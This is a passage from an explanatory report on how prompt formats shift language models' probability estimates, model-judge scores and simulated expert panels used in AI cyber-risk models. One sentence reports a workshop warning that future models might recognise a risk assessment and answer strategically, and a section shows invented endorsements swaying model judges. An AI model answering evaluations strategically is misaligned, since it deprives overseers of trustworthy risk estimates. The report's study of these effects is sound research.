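| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 76% |

The two token scores had nearly the same ECE but tended to err in opposite directions. The average token score was 15% after the question alone, which was usually too low, and 73% after the original prompt, which was too high for every model and set of questions. The context also changed whether stated confidence discriminated better or worse than token probabilities, so a researcher could report either result from the same answers. Which score was better calibrated changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only clear cases. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were also sensitive to the context.

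Most of the shift appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a short guess. A chat model may answer a plain question in a full sentence, so a bare name gets a low probability even if the model has learned that it is correct. It therefore makes more sense to measure the score under the original prompt, which produced the answer.

Stated confidence also had a weakness in this study: when Kim and Kang supplied an answer to rate, the model stated almost as much confidence in a plausible wrong answer as in the correct one.

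Yes-or-no forecasts have only two options, so differences in wording should matter less. But the token probability may still be more extreme than the model's actual estimate, as it may have been for the larger models with coin flips.

### Assigning probabilities to every interval

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, the range is usually too narrow. Psychologists call this overprecision. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) introduced a method that significantly reduces it. As Hu and Simmons (2023) describe the method, people see all the possible outcomes divided into intervals and state the probability that each interval contains the correct answer. The researcher can then work out a 90% range from those probabilities.

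For example, an analyst might estimate the percentage of staff who will click on a test phishing email:

| Interval | 0–10% | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | 40–50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 10% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, cutting off 5% of the probability at each end leaves a range from 10% to 45%. Asked directly for a 90% range, the same analyst might have answered "20% to 35%", which covers only about 53% of the probability in the table.

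The method's advantage held for different overall ranges and interval sizes. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* also reports that people who had used the method considered more values when they later gave ranges in the conventional way. This suggests that the method works partly by drawing attention to outcomes people would otherwise ignore.

The parallel with language models is closest when the model has to estimate a quantity. For a yes-or-no event, a single probability describes both outcomes, so several candidate probabilities reduce to their weighted mean. If a model gives a weight of 0.5 to 90%, 0.3 to 70% and 0.2 to 40%, its overall probability is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.08 = 74%. The spread of the candidates may indicate how much the estimate could change with new evidence, but it does not change the forecast.

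### One estimate against five weighted estimates

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested weighted candidates on everyday inferences. Each item has a situation from a photo caption, a statement that may be true of it, and further sentences that make the statement more or less likely. Jhang illustrates this reasoning with wet ground and umbrellas, which suggest rain until one learns of a water-splashing festival nearby.

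The models estimated the probability of each statement in separate prompts that presented it alone, with a sentence that strengthened it, and with a sentence that weakened it. They gave one probability in the direct format and five in the multi-estimate format, each with a weight, from which Jhang calculated the weighted mean. The main experiment collected about 23,400 answers from 15 configurations of 13 models. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at two levels of reasoning effort, and Qwen3 8B ran both locally and through an online service.

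The table shows six of the configurations. Extreme answers are at most 5% or at least 95%. Movement is half the gap between the estimates after the strengthening and weakening sentences, so a positive number means the model's estimates moved in the right direction on average.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
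|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3 8B (local) | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14% | 4% | 17.6 points | 15.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 32% | 23% | 28.3 points | 24.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 18% | 22.0 points | 22.5 points |

Asking for five estimates reduced extreme answers in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. It also made 14 of them less responsive to the new sentence, nine of them by more than 5 points. The other configuration, Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed no clear change in responsiveness.

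The smaller models' updates differed in frequency and direction as well as size. When asked for one estimate, OLMo left its earlier number unchanged after 29% of the new sentences. When asked for five, it almost always moved, but the share of moves in the wrong direction rose from about 16% to 40%. The extra candidates therefore seem to have added a good deal of noise. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of wrong moves hardly changed.

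The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate. If a sentence should raise a probability from 60% to 70%, a format that raises it to 95% scores higher on movement than one that raises it to 72%, although 72% is much closer to the right answer. Smaller movement could therefore be an improvement, especially as other experiments have found that models over-react to evidence. But fewer extreme answers could also make the estimates worse, because some statements about a photograph are 98% likely. Without outcomes or a correct size for each update, the experiment can't show whether giving five estimates makes a model better or worse calibrated.

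The work on several guesses doesn't fill the gap either, because its candidates are different answers to a question, such as four possible capital cities, and their probabilities cannot total more than 100%. Jhang's candidates are different probabilities for the same statement, so they can all be high.

Having fewer forecasts at the extremes makes it easier to tell whether a model responds to supporting evidence, because a forecast that starts at 100% can't rise.

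### Weights and reasoning

After seeing the main results, Jhang compared the weighted mean of the five estimates with their plain average and with the estimate that had the largest weight. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the top-weighted estimate moved most in response to new evidence and the plain average moved least. Compared with the direct format, Gemma 4 31B's movement was 7.0 points lower with the plain average, 2.9 points lower with the weighted mean and 0.6 points higher with the top-weighted estimate. The weights therefore contained useful information for most models. OLMo was the exception, and its weights added up to roughly 1 in fewer than a third of its answers.

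In a smaller test, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged 30 situations in several formats, including a new one that asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before a single probability. Movement here is the average over both ways of introducing the added sentence, as a fact and as something someone said.

| Format | GPT-4o mini, movement | GPT-4o mini, extreme answers | GPT-4.1 mini, movement | GPT-4.1 mini, extreme answers |
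|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 21.6 points | 13% | 20.5 points | 18% |
| Reasoning, then one estimate | 19.7 points | 9% | 21.2 points | 11% |
| Five weighted estimates | 13.2 points | 6% | 12.0 points | 18% |
| Five estimates without weights | 18.7 points | 9% | 18.3 points | 11% |

Having the models reason before answering reduced extreme answers about as much as asking for five estimates without weights, and it preserved slightly more of the movement. The models also more reliably moved further up after a strengthening sentence than after a weakening one. Dropping the weights restored much of the lost movement, but it also cut the spread of the five estimates by more than half. The models may have struggled to write varied estimates and sensible weights at the same time.

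This test is too small to settle which format to use, and both models are old. The main experiment slightly supports using more reasoning. When asked for one estimate, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave extreme answers 39% of the time at low reasoning effort and 32% at high effort.

### "Someone said that"

In half of the updates, Jhang introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". This change reduced movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, and had no clear effect on GPT-OSS 120B or Qwen3.5 4B.

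The two introductions convey different information, and giving less weight to hearsay is reasonable, so this difference is not in itself a format bias. But the models did more than discount the sentence. In all seven configurations where Jhang reports the comparison, a larger share of updates went in the wrong direction with the hearsay introduction. In OLMo, that share rose from 16% to 22%.

In an item about two college football players, the weakening sentence said that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated this as fact, but raised it to 100% when the prompt attributed it to someone. The model may have rejected the attributed claim as absurd, but that would only justify staying near 80%. An analyst who pastes a witness report into a prompt should therefore expect the phrase that introduces it to affect the result, sometimes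 by a lot.

### The mode and mean of a judge's scores

A model judge that scores outputs from 1 to 9 has a probability for each possible score. The most likely score is the mode, and it is what the judge writes when it always picks the most likely token. The mean multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a judge scores two chatbot replies for safety, where 9 is safest:

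| Score | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7 | 7.10 |
| Reply B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 7 | 6.05 |

Replies A and B have the same mode, but A's mean is about a point higher. If a person reviews every reply that scores below 6.5, they will review B when the score is the mean but not when it is the mode.

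*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean and the mode of a model's judgment distribution, using GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges. The judges had to identify which of two responses people preferred by scoring each separately, scoring both in one prompt, or naming the better one. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, each a combination of judge, judging format, set of questions, and whether the judge reasoned first.

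Most of the gain seems to come from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored responses separately without reasoning, the mode gave a tie in 17% of pairs on RewardBench, one of the two benchmarks. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs. Breaking the ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, and the actual rise was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 points of the 7.1-point gain. The mean recovers slight preferences that are lost in whole-number scores, but it corrects few clear mistakes.

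The mean has a weakness too. A judge that is certain of a 5 has the same mean as one split evenly between 1 and 9, although the second case deserves a closer look. Wang and colleagues tested a risk-averse version that subtracts a measure of how far the scores fall below the mean:

risk-averse score = mean − √(average of squared shortfalls below the mean)

Scores above the mean count as a shortfall of zero. This gives 7.10 − 0.64 = 6.46 for reply A and 6.05 − 1.59 = 4.46 for reply B, so the gap between them roughly doubles. This version was slightly more accurate than the mean in most comparisons, such as 79.9% against 79.3% for Llama on RewardBench. Its main appeal for safety reviews is that a 15% chance of a very low score lowers the result a lot.

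### Reasoning before scoring

Asking the judge for a brief explanation before it scored narrowed the distribution of scores in every comparison that Wang and colleagues report. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, the standard deviation fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the 1-to-9 scale. Because of this sharpening, described earlier, the mean provides little information beyond the mode.

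When scores were taken as the mean of the judge's score distribution, judges that scored responses were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. When judges scored each response separately on RewardBench, reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% but GPT-4o's only from 88.0% to 87.4%. With the mode, reasoning slightly helped GPT-4o, so whether an explanation is worthwhile can depend on whether the user takes the mean or the mode.

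When judges had to name the better response, reasoning usually helped, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, the open model Prometheus 2 7B reached 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without it, which is worse than chance. Comparing two long responses in one step may be too hard for a small model, so reasoning helps more than losing information from the distribution hurts.

These results do not show that reasoning harms every judge. None of the four models had special training in long reasoning, and each wrote only one explanation per judgment. Averaging over several explanations might have restored the lost spread.

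### Score ranges

A finer scale lets a judge express smaller differences, but the judge may not do so. Wang and colleagues also tried a scale from 1 to 99. When they used the mode as the score, ties fell from 35% to 24% of pairs for Llama but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. When they used the mean, rounded to a whole number, GPT-4o's ties fell from 16% to 3%. The distribution contained finer distinctions that were missing from the most likely score, perhaps because judges tend to give round numbers, as they do when stating confidence.

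Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, combined a finer scale with the mean. They counted conflicts in which a judge's separate scores disagreed with its direct comparison of the same two responses. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of this drop comes from how they defined a conflict. Equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even breaking ties at random would remove some conflicts.

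No single range suits every task. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested scales that start at 1 and end at 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100, and measured how well small judges' rankings agreed with people's in 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each scale was the best in at least one combination, and the mean did better than the mode in most. Choosing the scale on one set of examples and testing it on another worked better than always using 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A team with even a modest number of human ratings can therefore use them to choose a scale, which is safer than copying one from another project.

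### Framing and endorsements

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) examined Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, three programs built to make judgments. They return a choice or score with its probabilities, without writing an answer. The researchers collected 702,000 judgments of humour, helpfulness and summaries, changing how they presented the texts but not the texts themselves.

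Changing the rating scale affected Jev's scores more than its rankings. On a scale of 0 to 100, its humour scores fell by 7.6 points when the rubric had seven levels instead of four, and its relevance scores for summaries rose by 5.9 points when the rubric had three levels instead of five. The new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.96 or higher. As with clinicians' estimates of violence, a fixed cut-off can therefore flag different cases when the scale changes. The new rubrics also described the levels differently, so the number of levels may not be the only cause.

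When Agrawal and Mamidi asked the program Clef which of two summaries was worse, rather than which was better, and treated the other as its preference, its agreement with people fell by 23 percentage points. On the helpfulness task, Clef picked the same response as both more helpful and less helpful in 68% of pairs. Perplexity's agreement with people hardly changed.

All three programs favoured a text when the prompt claimed that 80% of earlier readers preferred it and 20% preferred the other, even though the prompt told them to judge only the texts. Reversing these invented figures changed Perplexity's choice of the funnier text in 40% of pairs. Swapping labels that attributed one summary to a human and the other to an AI changed Clef's choice in 40% of pairs. Using the full probabilities does not protect against such cues, because the cues shift the probabilities.

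General-purpose models show similar effects in surveys. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model replied with a number or the option's full text. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a 0-to-1 scale.

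### Repeated sampling without token access

Computing the mean of a judge's scores from a single run requires token probabilities. So do the methods based on "True" and "False" or on the digits of a stated number. Some commercial services return only text, but their users can ask for several candidates in one answer or run the same prompt many times.

Averaging the scores from repeated runs approximates the mean of the distribution. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as GPT-4o's did without reasoning, an average of ten runs will typically be off by about 0.8/√10, or 0.25 points. That is precise enough to separate replies A and B most of the time. Rare scores are harder to find. Reply B has a 15% chance of a score of 2, so there is a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that none of the ten runs will produce it.

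The sampling settings also matter. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most likely token each time, so repeated runs return little more than the mode. Another common setting samples only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With a total of 70%, reply B could receive only a 6 or a 7, never a 2. Tian and colleagues used this setting, the default, for the Claude models, so their estimates may overstate how consistent those models' answers were.

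For questions with a correct answer, Xiong and colleagues measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed, and also tried weighting each run by its stated confidence. Suppose three runs answer "Paris" with 90%, 80% and 70% confidence, and two answer "Lyon" with 95% and 85%. The plain share for Paris is 60%, and the weighted share is 240/420, or 57%. Sampling several answers made it easier to detect the models' errors, though no method was always best.

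When the model reasons first, repeated runs also capture how much its answer varies with the line of argument, which token probabilities from a single run miss. Each additional run takes more compute, but asking for several candidates in one answer is not a reliable substitute. When Jhang asked the same question twice, Qwen3's single estimates differed by 9.6 points on average and the weighted means of its candidates by 7.7. OLMo's single estimates differed by 7.7 points and its weighted means by 9.5. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed by only about 2 points in either format, so repeating the question would gain little.

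Such consistency can be misleading. Perplexity Decider changed its choice of the funnier text in fewer than one in a thousand repeated requests, but it changed 40% of its choices when an invented endorsement was reversed.

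## Panels of models that estimate AI risk

Quantitative models of AI risk combine many of these format choices. Each risk model needs dozens of estimates, and human experts who can supply them are scarce and expensive. Researchers have begun to use panels of simulated experts instead, in which one language model usually plays several experts.

### How a risk model divides an attack

The nine cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining access to a network or moving between its computers. The step probabilities multiply, and each one after the first is conditional on the success of the steps before it:

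P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

In practice, experts condition each estimate on the success of the previous step.

Overlooking that condition can badly distort the result. Suppose half of companies have weak security, so breaking in and stealing files always work, and half have strong security, so both always fail. The chance of breaking in is 50%. An attacker who gets in must be at a weak company, so the chance of then stealing files is 100% and the whole attack succeeds 50% of the time. An expert who ignores the condition and answers 50% to both questions implies a success rate of 25%.

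Each question also fixes how capable the attacker's AI is. Experts read a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, the chance that a crime group with full access to this AI could write a certain type of malware. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. An attack scenario with ten such quantities and five capability levels requires 50 sets of answers from each expert.

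In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues discuss how finely to divide a scenario, which is a choice of elicitation format. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark. But experts may imagine different ways of carrying out the same narrow step, and an explicit list of steps will miss some routes that a broad judgment would have covered.

Most of these estimates can never be checked against outcomes. Attackers don't publish their failures, and many questions concern AI capabilities that do not exist yet. Even years of data reveal little about very rare events. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several specified capabilities. Ten years without such an epidemic would have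 a probability of 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so observing this would barely help distinguish between the two rates.

### The simulated experts in the cyber risk models

Nine human experts answered the questions for one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided estimates for all nine, using a procedure with four parts:

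1. **Profile.** The prompt describes one of five security experts. The methodology paper gives the example of a "red team operator", whom companies hire to attack their own systems and who focuses on what works in practice.
2. **Analysis.** The model works out what skills the benchmark task requires and how much an AI with those skills would help an attacker.
3. **Estimate and rationale.** The model sets a plausible range, checks itself for overconfidence and underconfidence, considers what its numbers would imply, and gives a final estimate with a short explanation.
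4. **Averaging.** The five experts count equally. For a single quantity, the panel's estimate is the plain mean.

The researchers used only one round of estimates because a second round, held after the model had seen the combined estimates, did not noticeably improve them in an early test. A human expert then reviewed all the estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

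Such differences compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities were each 55% lower, their product would be 0.45³, or about an eleventh, of the original. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could therefore be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate, even though the two groups agreed closely on the probabilities.

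The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did. This may reflect real agreement, or five profiles in one model may be less diverse than nine people with different careers. In that case, a reader who takes the narrow spread as a sign of certainty would trust the simulated panel too much.

The simulated experts' estimates of total risk did not always rise with the difficulty of the benchmark task. They should have risen, because an AI that can solve a harder task can, by assumption, solve all the easier ones. The human experts' estimates rose steadily, perhaps partly because the humans saw all the task descriptions at once, which makes an inconsistent answer easy to notice. The simulated experts' estimates may also have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, or the difficulty ranking itself may have been wrong.

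The request for a range caused another problem. In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI reduces the risk. They argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates for attacks without AI, which lowered the averages further. For a quantity without an upper limit, the risk model calculates the mean as

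mean = (lower limit + 4 × best guess + upper limit) / 6

Suppose the best guess for the damage from an attack is $100,000, with limits of $50,000 and $650,000. The expected damage is then about $183,000. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess and lower limit but gives an upper limit of $150,000, the expected damage falls by 45%, to $100,000.

### Scalable Delphi

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts independently give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave every role to language models. Reproducing a human study this way cost between $2 and $76 per model.

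Five simulated experts with different profiles receive the same evidence, and each writes an estimate and a rationale. A mediator, also a language model, summarises the numbers and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them to anyone. The experts then revise their estimates. The panel's answer is usually the mean, or the median when a few very large values would distort the mean.

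Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel's accuracy by hiding an AI agent's published success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from the results and descriptions of other agents. On three benchmarks, estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

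Memory of published scores doesn't explain this accuracy. The models made errors about three to four times as large when asked to recall scores on one of the benchmarks without seeing the other agents' results. The panels also used the evidence they received. The correlations on two benchmarks were negative when the names of the agents and the benchmark were hidden, but above 0.9 when the panels had full information.

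On the third benchmark, BountyBench, part of the high correlation came from differences between types of task. Agents are much better at repairing security flaws than at finding them, so a panel that predicts this difference will get a high correlation even if it can't tell the agents apart. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

These tests are also easier than the questions in a risk model, because the known scores of similar agents limit how wrong a forecast can be. Nobody knows the success rates of similar criminals using similar AI systems. The tests used only one round, so they don't measure whether the mediator's feedback improves accuracy.

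The simulated experts also gave plausible ranges, which contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They did not attach a confidence level to these ranges, so it is hard to say how often the ranges should have contained the true value. But ranges that miss the true value more than half the time are too narrow for most uses, and a risk model that treated them as 90% ranges would badly understate the uncertainty.

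### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also reproduced three studies of human experts, using two rounds. One was *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which asked two panels for the probability that an attacker with AI help would succeed in developing malware, given a 25% chance without AI. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the panel with the higher estimates by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. How closely a model agrees with human experts therefore depends partly on which experts a researcher recruits.

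In the ransomware study with nine experts, the simulated panels again came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. The table shows the final estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
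| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's panel implies 13 times as many attacks as the human panel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than the same nine people, so a single correction would not work for all language models. The written rationales don't explain the difference between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, because both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and competition among criminals, but gave very different numbers.

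In the third study, scientists had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Lorenz and Fritz then reran GPT-5.1's panel with observations made after the original study, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that new evidence can change the panel's answer, but not that the change was the right size.

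### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One disagreement between the human and simulated experts in the ransomware study came from the wording of a question. The experts had to estimate the average ransom for successful attacks. According to their worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts assumed the question covered only victims who pay, and started from $550,000. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts included the victims who pay nothing, and started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

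Both readings are reasonable, but they describe different quantities. If an expert's estimate already includes the payment rate and the risk model multiplies by that rate again, the expected ransom comes out 70% too low. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask explicitly for the amount paid by victims who pay. The table shows median estimates from the first round, in thousands of dollars.

| | AI solves easiest task | AI solves hardest task |
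|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, new wording | 575 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 575 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, new wording | 575 | 1,000 |

With the new wording, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000, so the initial gap disappeared. Opus 4.1 still expected very capable AI to raise ransoms by more than the human experts expected. Under the original wording, that steep rise had partly hidden the misunderstanding, because someone who compared only the estimates for the hardest task would have seen $575,000 against $750,000, which looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

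The mediator's feedback made the problem worse in Opus 4.1's panel. One expert had read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the easiest task. The mediator told the panel that its mean was $254,000 and that one expert was much higher. That expert then cut its estimate to $275,000 because the original figure was an outlier. In GPT-5.1's panel, the expert who had read the question as intended kept its answer and suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Feedback can therefore increase agreement by removing the best answer, which is also the clearest sign that the question is ambiguous.

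Requiring a rationale did not reliably reveal that the experts had misunderstood the question and were answering a different one. Opus 4.1's reasoning traces contained the multiplication by 30%, but its rationales mentioned only general points, such as modest increases in ransoms.

### Which choices the researchers varied

Lorenz and Fritz's work allows several comparisons that hold most other choices fixed:

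| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Security specialists or uniform superforecaster profiles, GPT-5.1 | 3.0 points |
| The same, Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.9 points |
| Different profiles in one model, before feedback | 2.4 points |
| Different profiles in one model, after feedback | 0.5 points |
| Same profile in different models, before feedback | 4.8 points |
| Same profile in different models, after feedback | 4.4 points |

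The top two rows come from the malware study and the others from the ransomware study. Changing the model mattered more than changing the profile, and after feedback the five experts in one model were almost unanimous. Their errors are probably correlated too. By the formula for correlated measurements given earlier, five experts whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread before feedback and from disagreement between models, rather than from the final spread.

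They also varied the evidence and reworded the ransom question, but kept other choices fixed. They had every expert write a rationale and didn't test the same panel without rationales. They also didn't ask for the same probability both as a percentage and as odds, although the public's estimates of extinction risk differed enormously between two such formats. Murray and colleagues likewise used one prompt structure and one model for their published estimates in the cyber risk models.

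In the human comparisons, each simulated expert kept its conversation history from one task to the next, because human experts also remember their earlier answers. This can make related estimates more coherent, but models often stay close to earlier answers they can see. Lorenz and Fritz describe using a shared or a fresh conversation as a design choice and did not compare the two. So it is unclear how much of a panel's consistency across tasks comes from a stable view of the risk and how much from anchoring on earlier answers.

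### Cautions from a risk-modeling workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Some participants doubted whether simulated experts were valid, but there was strong interest in testing them because few people understand both AI and a particular field of risk. The paper, whose authors include several people who worked on the cyber risk models, describes the accuracy of simulated experts against known outcomes as an unresolved problem. Agreement with human experts can't resolve this problem, since human panels disagree with one another.

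Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they describe. Future models might recognise such an assessment and answer strategically. Policymakers may trust human judgment more, even where models forecast equally well. Jackson and colleagues favour combining automated estimates with human oversight and several methods.

They are also concerned about the structure of the risk models. Most assume the quantities are independent, but an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten quantities have 45 pairwise correlations, far more than experts could estimate well. Adding detail can therefore create false precision. When data are scarce, small changes in the assumptions can also greatly change the result.

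### Decision thresholds and chained steps

How much such a change matters depends on what people do with the estimate. Suppose an oversight team has to decide whether to pause an AI system that will cause serious harm with probability p. Let C_false be the cost of a pause when there would have been no harm, and C_miss the cost of the harm when the team does not pause. For simplicity, assume that a pause always prevents the harm and that a justified pause costs nothing. The expected costs are:

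- pausing: (1 − p) × C_false
- not pausing: p × C_miss

Pausing is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for pausing the system is 1/20, or 5%. A team that gets 3% from one elicitation format and 8% from another would let the system run on the first estimate and pause it on the second.

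One of those decisions is a mistake. If the true probability is 3%, pausing has an expected loss of 0.97 units, compared with 0.57 for letting the system run. If it is 8%, letting the system run has an expected loss of 1.52, compared with 0.92 for pausing. The same five-point shift from 40% to 45% would not change the decision. Format effects therefore matter most near the threshold, and for severe harms the threshold is a small probability, which is hard for people and models to express. If a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1%, and a model that answers in multiples of five could not give an estimate close to it.

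In a risk model, the final estimate can move this far because of modest shifts in its parts. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a true conditional probability of 50%, and that a format raises every answer by the same amount:

| Estimate for each step | Probability of the whole attack | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | Do not pause |
| 55% | 5.03% | Pause |
| 60% | 7.8% | Pause |

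Raising each of the five steps from 50% to 55% raises the total by 61%. Independent random errors of about a tenth in each step would typically change the total by only about 22% (√5 × 10%), because some would be too high and others too low. Adding more simulated experts would shrink these random errors, but not a shift that affects every expert who answers in the same format.

The effect of a five-percentage-point rise also depends on the starting probability. A rise from 80% to 85% multiplies the result by only 1.06, while a rise from 10% to 15% multiplies it by 1.5. If five steps each rose from 10% to 15%, the attack would seem 7.6 times as likely.

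Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but consider them useful for setting priorities. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give different estimates of annual damage and still show the same safeguard helping most. Rankings often stay the same when the format changes, as they did when clinicians judged the risk of violence on two scales. But when estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps, their ranking can change even if a format shifts every answer equally. An attack with two steps at 19% each has a 3.6% chance of success, and one with eight steps at 65% each has a 3.2% chance. If a format adds ten percentage points to every step, the chances become 8.4% and 10.0%, so the longer attack looks like the greater risk.

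## Measuring a format effect and correcting for it

Moving an estimate from 3% to 8% can reverse a decision, so it matters whether the change of format caused the move. Many of the experiments described so far can't show whether it did, because they also changed something else, such as the examples shown with the question, the wording of the facts or the amount of computation.

### An experiment that isolates the format

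A clean test uses the same questions and evidence in every format and starts each series of estimates in a fresh conversation. The questions should resolve after the model's training data end, and the evidence should be a fixed text collected before the outcome was known.

Letting the model search the web during the test can leak the outcome. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) asked a search service about a company's shares with a cut-off date in July 2024. The reply gave the price in July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. GPT-OSS-120B seemed to forecast better than all the other models they tested until they found that 17% of its searches had leaked information about outcomes.

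Four further rules keep other differences out of the comparison:

- **Order.** Shuffle the evidence, and use the same shuffled orders in every format.
- **Runs.** Repeat every estimate. Alur and colleagues report two Brier scores for one randomly chosen run per question on the same benchmark, 0.1182 and 0.1199, so chance alone can move a score by 0.0017.
- **Computation.** A running conversation about ten reports produces ten answers, so a model that gives only a final estimate should get a similar number of tokens, either as longer reasoning or as several answers to average. Where that is impossible, state the cost of each format.
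- **Failures.** Count refusals and unusable answers. A format in which the model refuses the hard questions will otherwise look more accurate.

Timing and reasoning may affect each other, so the experiment should test every combination of the two. Here are invented Brier scores for such a test:

| | Final estimate | Running updates | Effect of running updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.180 | 0.190 | +0.010 |
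| Reasoning | 0.170 | 0.165 | −0.005 |

Running updates do harm without reasoning and help with it, so on average they raise the score by only 0.0025. The difference between the two effects, −0.015, is the interaction. An experiment that tested timing only with reasoning switched on would miss it.

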